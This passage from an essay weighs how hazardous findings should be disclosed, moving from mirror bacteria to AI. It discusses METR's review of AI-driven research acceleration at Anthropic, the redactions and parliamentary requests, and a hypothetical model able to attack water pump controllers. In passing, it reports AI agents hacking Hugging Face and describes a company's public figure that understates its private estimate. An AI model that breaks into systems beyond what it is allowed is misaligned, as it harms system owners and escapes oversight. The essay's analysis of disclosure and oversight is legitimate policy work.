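They also warn that if 24 people discover a hazard and keep quiet, the 25th can still release it. If each of the 25 has only a 5 percent chance of deciding that publishing is a good idea, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. So they urge people to consult others first.

### Mirror life

The warning about mirror life is the best recent example of anticipating a hazard. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and escape the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article.

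They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund work toward that goal unless convincing new evidence showed it was safe. They thought the technology was at least ten years away.

The group began with private discussions and brought in specialists in subjects such as immunology, ecology and biosecurity before going public. Some of its members had been interested in making mirror cells, and Kate Adamala had been working toward one before she gave it up. This was an important argument for publishing, because well-meaning scientists were already working toward something dangerous and could have continued if nobody had warned them. Warning only those already in the field would have missed students and funders who might take up the work later.

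Publishing the warning drew attention to a possible weapon, but attackers couldn't act on it for years, while funding agencies could act immediately. The mousepox researchers didn't have that lead time, because they recognized the problem only after they had their result. AI companies, too, usually discover dangerous abilities only after a model has them.

### Reporting AI capabilities in confidence

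In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a way for AI companies to report such discoveries. They called it coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, or abilities with both helpful and harmful uses. A developer or outside tester who found evidence of a dangerous ability would report it to a central coordinator. The coordinator would check the report and pass it to the agencies or companies that could prepare a defense. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.

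The idea comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. Anthropic did roughly this with Project Glasswing. In Ding's model, a confidential channel can also make rivals less likely to speed up after a public warning.

Once a software flaw is patched, its details are much safer to publish. Most AI abilities have no such fix. If a model becomes good at helping amateurs with laboratory work, nobody can patch biology, so there may never be an obvious time to tell the public. A coordinator would need a deadline or some other rule for disclosure, or confidential reports could stay confidential forever.

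Governments already get some private information. In a December 3 answer published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister said that Britain's AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before their release. But companies can opt out. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The institute can still test most leading models, but officials can't count on seeing any particular one.

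After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to the AI minister to ask what companies had to report about such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking out of a public research agency whose chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while keeping his post. Companies will worry about the same kind of leak from any government office that receives their secrets, particularly if its staff might soon work for a competitor.

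### What METR found at Anthropic

The most ambitious attempt at selective disclosure in AI so far is METR's investigation of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The question matters to outsiders because a company whose AI helps build the next AI could outpace everyone trying to supervise it.

In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work.

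In another risk report, published in August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

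METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed its own early warning threshold. METR thought "about two" would have been more informative to the public than "under two".

This is an unusually well-documented case of understatement, though a fairly mild one. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3, and would not learn that the company thought it might have passed 2. Outsiders know about the omission only because METR read both versions. British officials made a similar mistake about mad cow disease when they passed on the reassuring estimate without the doubts.

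For its own investigation, which ran from August 12 to October 29, METR got test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff, but it didn't get to use the models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup by October.

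The evidence that METR could publish is fairly shaky. One index that combines many tests rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Unreleased models made a real difference to the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos, with no lasting change in pace.

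METR also guarded against exaggeration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If that number had leaked by itself, it would have made a striking but misleading headline. METR treated it as very loose evidence, since a faster programmer may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

### The redactions

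Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered, but not what had been redacted. It noted that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

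Anthropic had the right to veto or cut *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions. The review covered whether models might misbehave, which is much less useful to a competitor than how to speed up research. The lack of redactions fits the company's explanation, but it also fits a wish to protect trade secrets.

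The redactions left the finding itself public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported it to a general audience on the day METR published. Rivals therefore learned that using AI for research seems worthwhile, which might encourage them to do more of it, but they didn't learn how Anthropic does it.

This was probably a good trade. The leading companies already use AI in their own research and can measure the results, so they learned less from the headline than everyone else did. Many outsiders, including METR's own team, had not expected such a large acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them if the alternative was no report.

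It is unclear whether Anthropic needed to redact so much. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this argument without endorsing it. For an earlier risk report in 2025, Anthropic had asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A similar comment would help readers here, because METR knows what the redacted passages contain and doesn't sell AI models.

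A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report on November 27, and Anthropic refused on December 4. In the company's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said the refusal added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

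Byrne's second request is harder to refuse. Fear of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish something, but a weaker reason to withhold it from members of Parliament, who don't train AI models. Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks.

### One finding and four audiences

Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can break into a certain make of water pump controller over the internet and shut it down. The model succeeds in 30 of 50 trials, while the previous model, five months older, succeeded in 2 of 50. The engineers think a new training method explains the difference.

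| Audience | What it needs | What would add only risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public | That the model usually succeeds, that the company hasn't released it, and when a fix should be ready | The make of the controller before the fix, and the steps of the attack |
| Government | The make, where waterworks use it, both success rates, and how soon other models may catch up | The training method |
| Outside evaluator | The model, the records of all 100 trials, and how the company chose its tests | The names of the waterworks at risk |
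| Rival | That the danger exists, how to test its own models for it, and which safeguards worked | The training method, and how far the company is ahead |

The government would also pass the steps of the attack to the controller's manufacturer, which needs them to build the fix.

The main difficulty is that rivals read whatever the public reads. The jump from 2 successes to 30 is the best evidence a voter could have that these abilities are improving quickly, but a competitor could also infer from it that somebody has found a much better way to train models. The company could publish a rounded version, for example that success went from rare to more likely than not within a year. The evaluator could then confirm that the rounding was fair, using the same check that caught "not yet by a factor of 2".

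The information an audience needs also depends on its question. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the model is dangerous can ignore how the company trained it, but one who wants to know how quickly the next model will arrive, as METR did, needs those details. A government deciding whether to halt training may need them too.

### Where biology is a poor guide

In biology, the people who should see hazardous information and the people who shouldn't are mostly different people. Nobody feared the laboratories that corrected the claim about botulinum toxin, for example. In AI, the researchers best able to spot a mistake in Anthropic's redacted evidence probably work for OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic wants to keep it from them. Independent evaluators have to check the evidence instead, and there are few of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon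 filters off* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one.

AI researchers also rediscover things much faster than biologists do. In Bakerlee and Alexanian's example, ten years of secrecy prevented a third of the possible exposure to the weapon. If rivals would find the same thing in six months, secrecy prevents only half a year of exposure out of 30 years, and publishing raises the risk from that one hazard by less than 2 percent. Defenders also get only a six-month head start, but that can be enough to fix software, whereas a new vaccine or drug often takes years. Short secrets therefore make more sense in AI than permanent ones. The exception is a method that speeds up research, since a rival who gets it six months early may use the time to find other improvements.

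The financial incentives also differ. A biologist who leaves out a sequence usually gives up some credit and annoys colleagues, so people have some reason to believe the stated motive. An AI company that withholds its research methods keeps an advantage worth a lot of money. White's letter called the redacted material both "highly commercially sensitive" and able to accelerate other developers, which are nearly the same property. Both reasons can be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much the company would withhold if safety were its only concern.

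Governments also have less control over AI research. The American government paid for Kawaoka's and Fouchier's research, so it could attach conditions to the next grant. AI companies raise their money privately, and officials who want to see a result generally have to ask for it or pass a law. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

Any confidential arrangement also depends on whether the people who hold the secrets can protect them. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds unreleased results from several competing companies is an attractive target, and it would have to protect those results about as well as the companies do.
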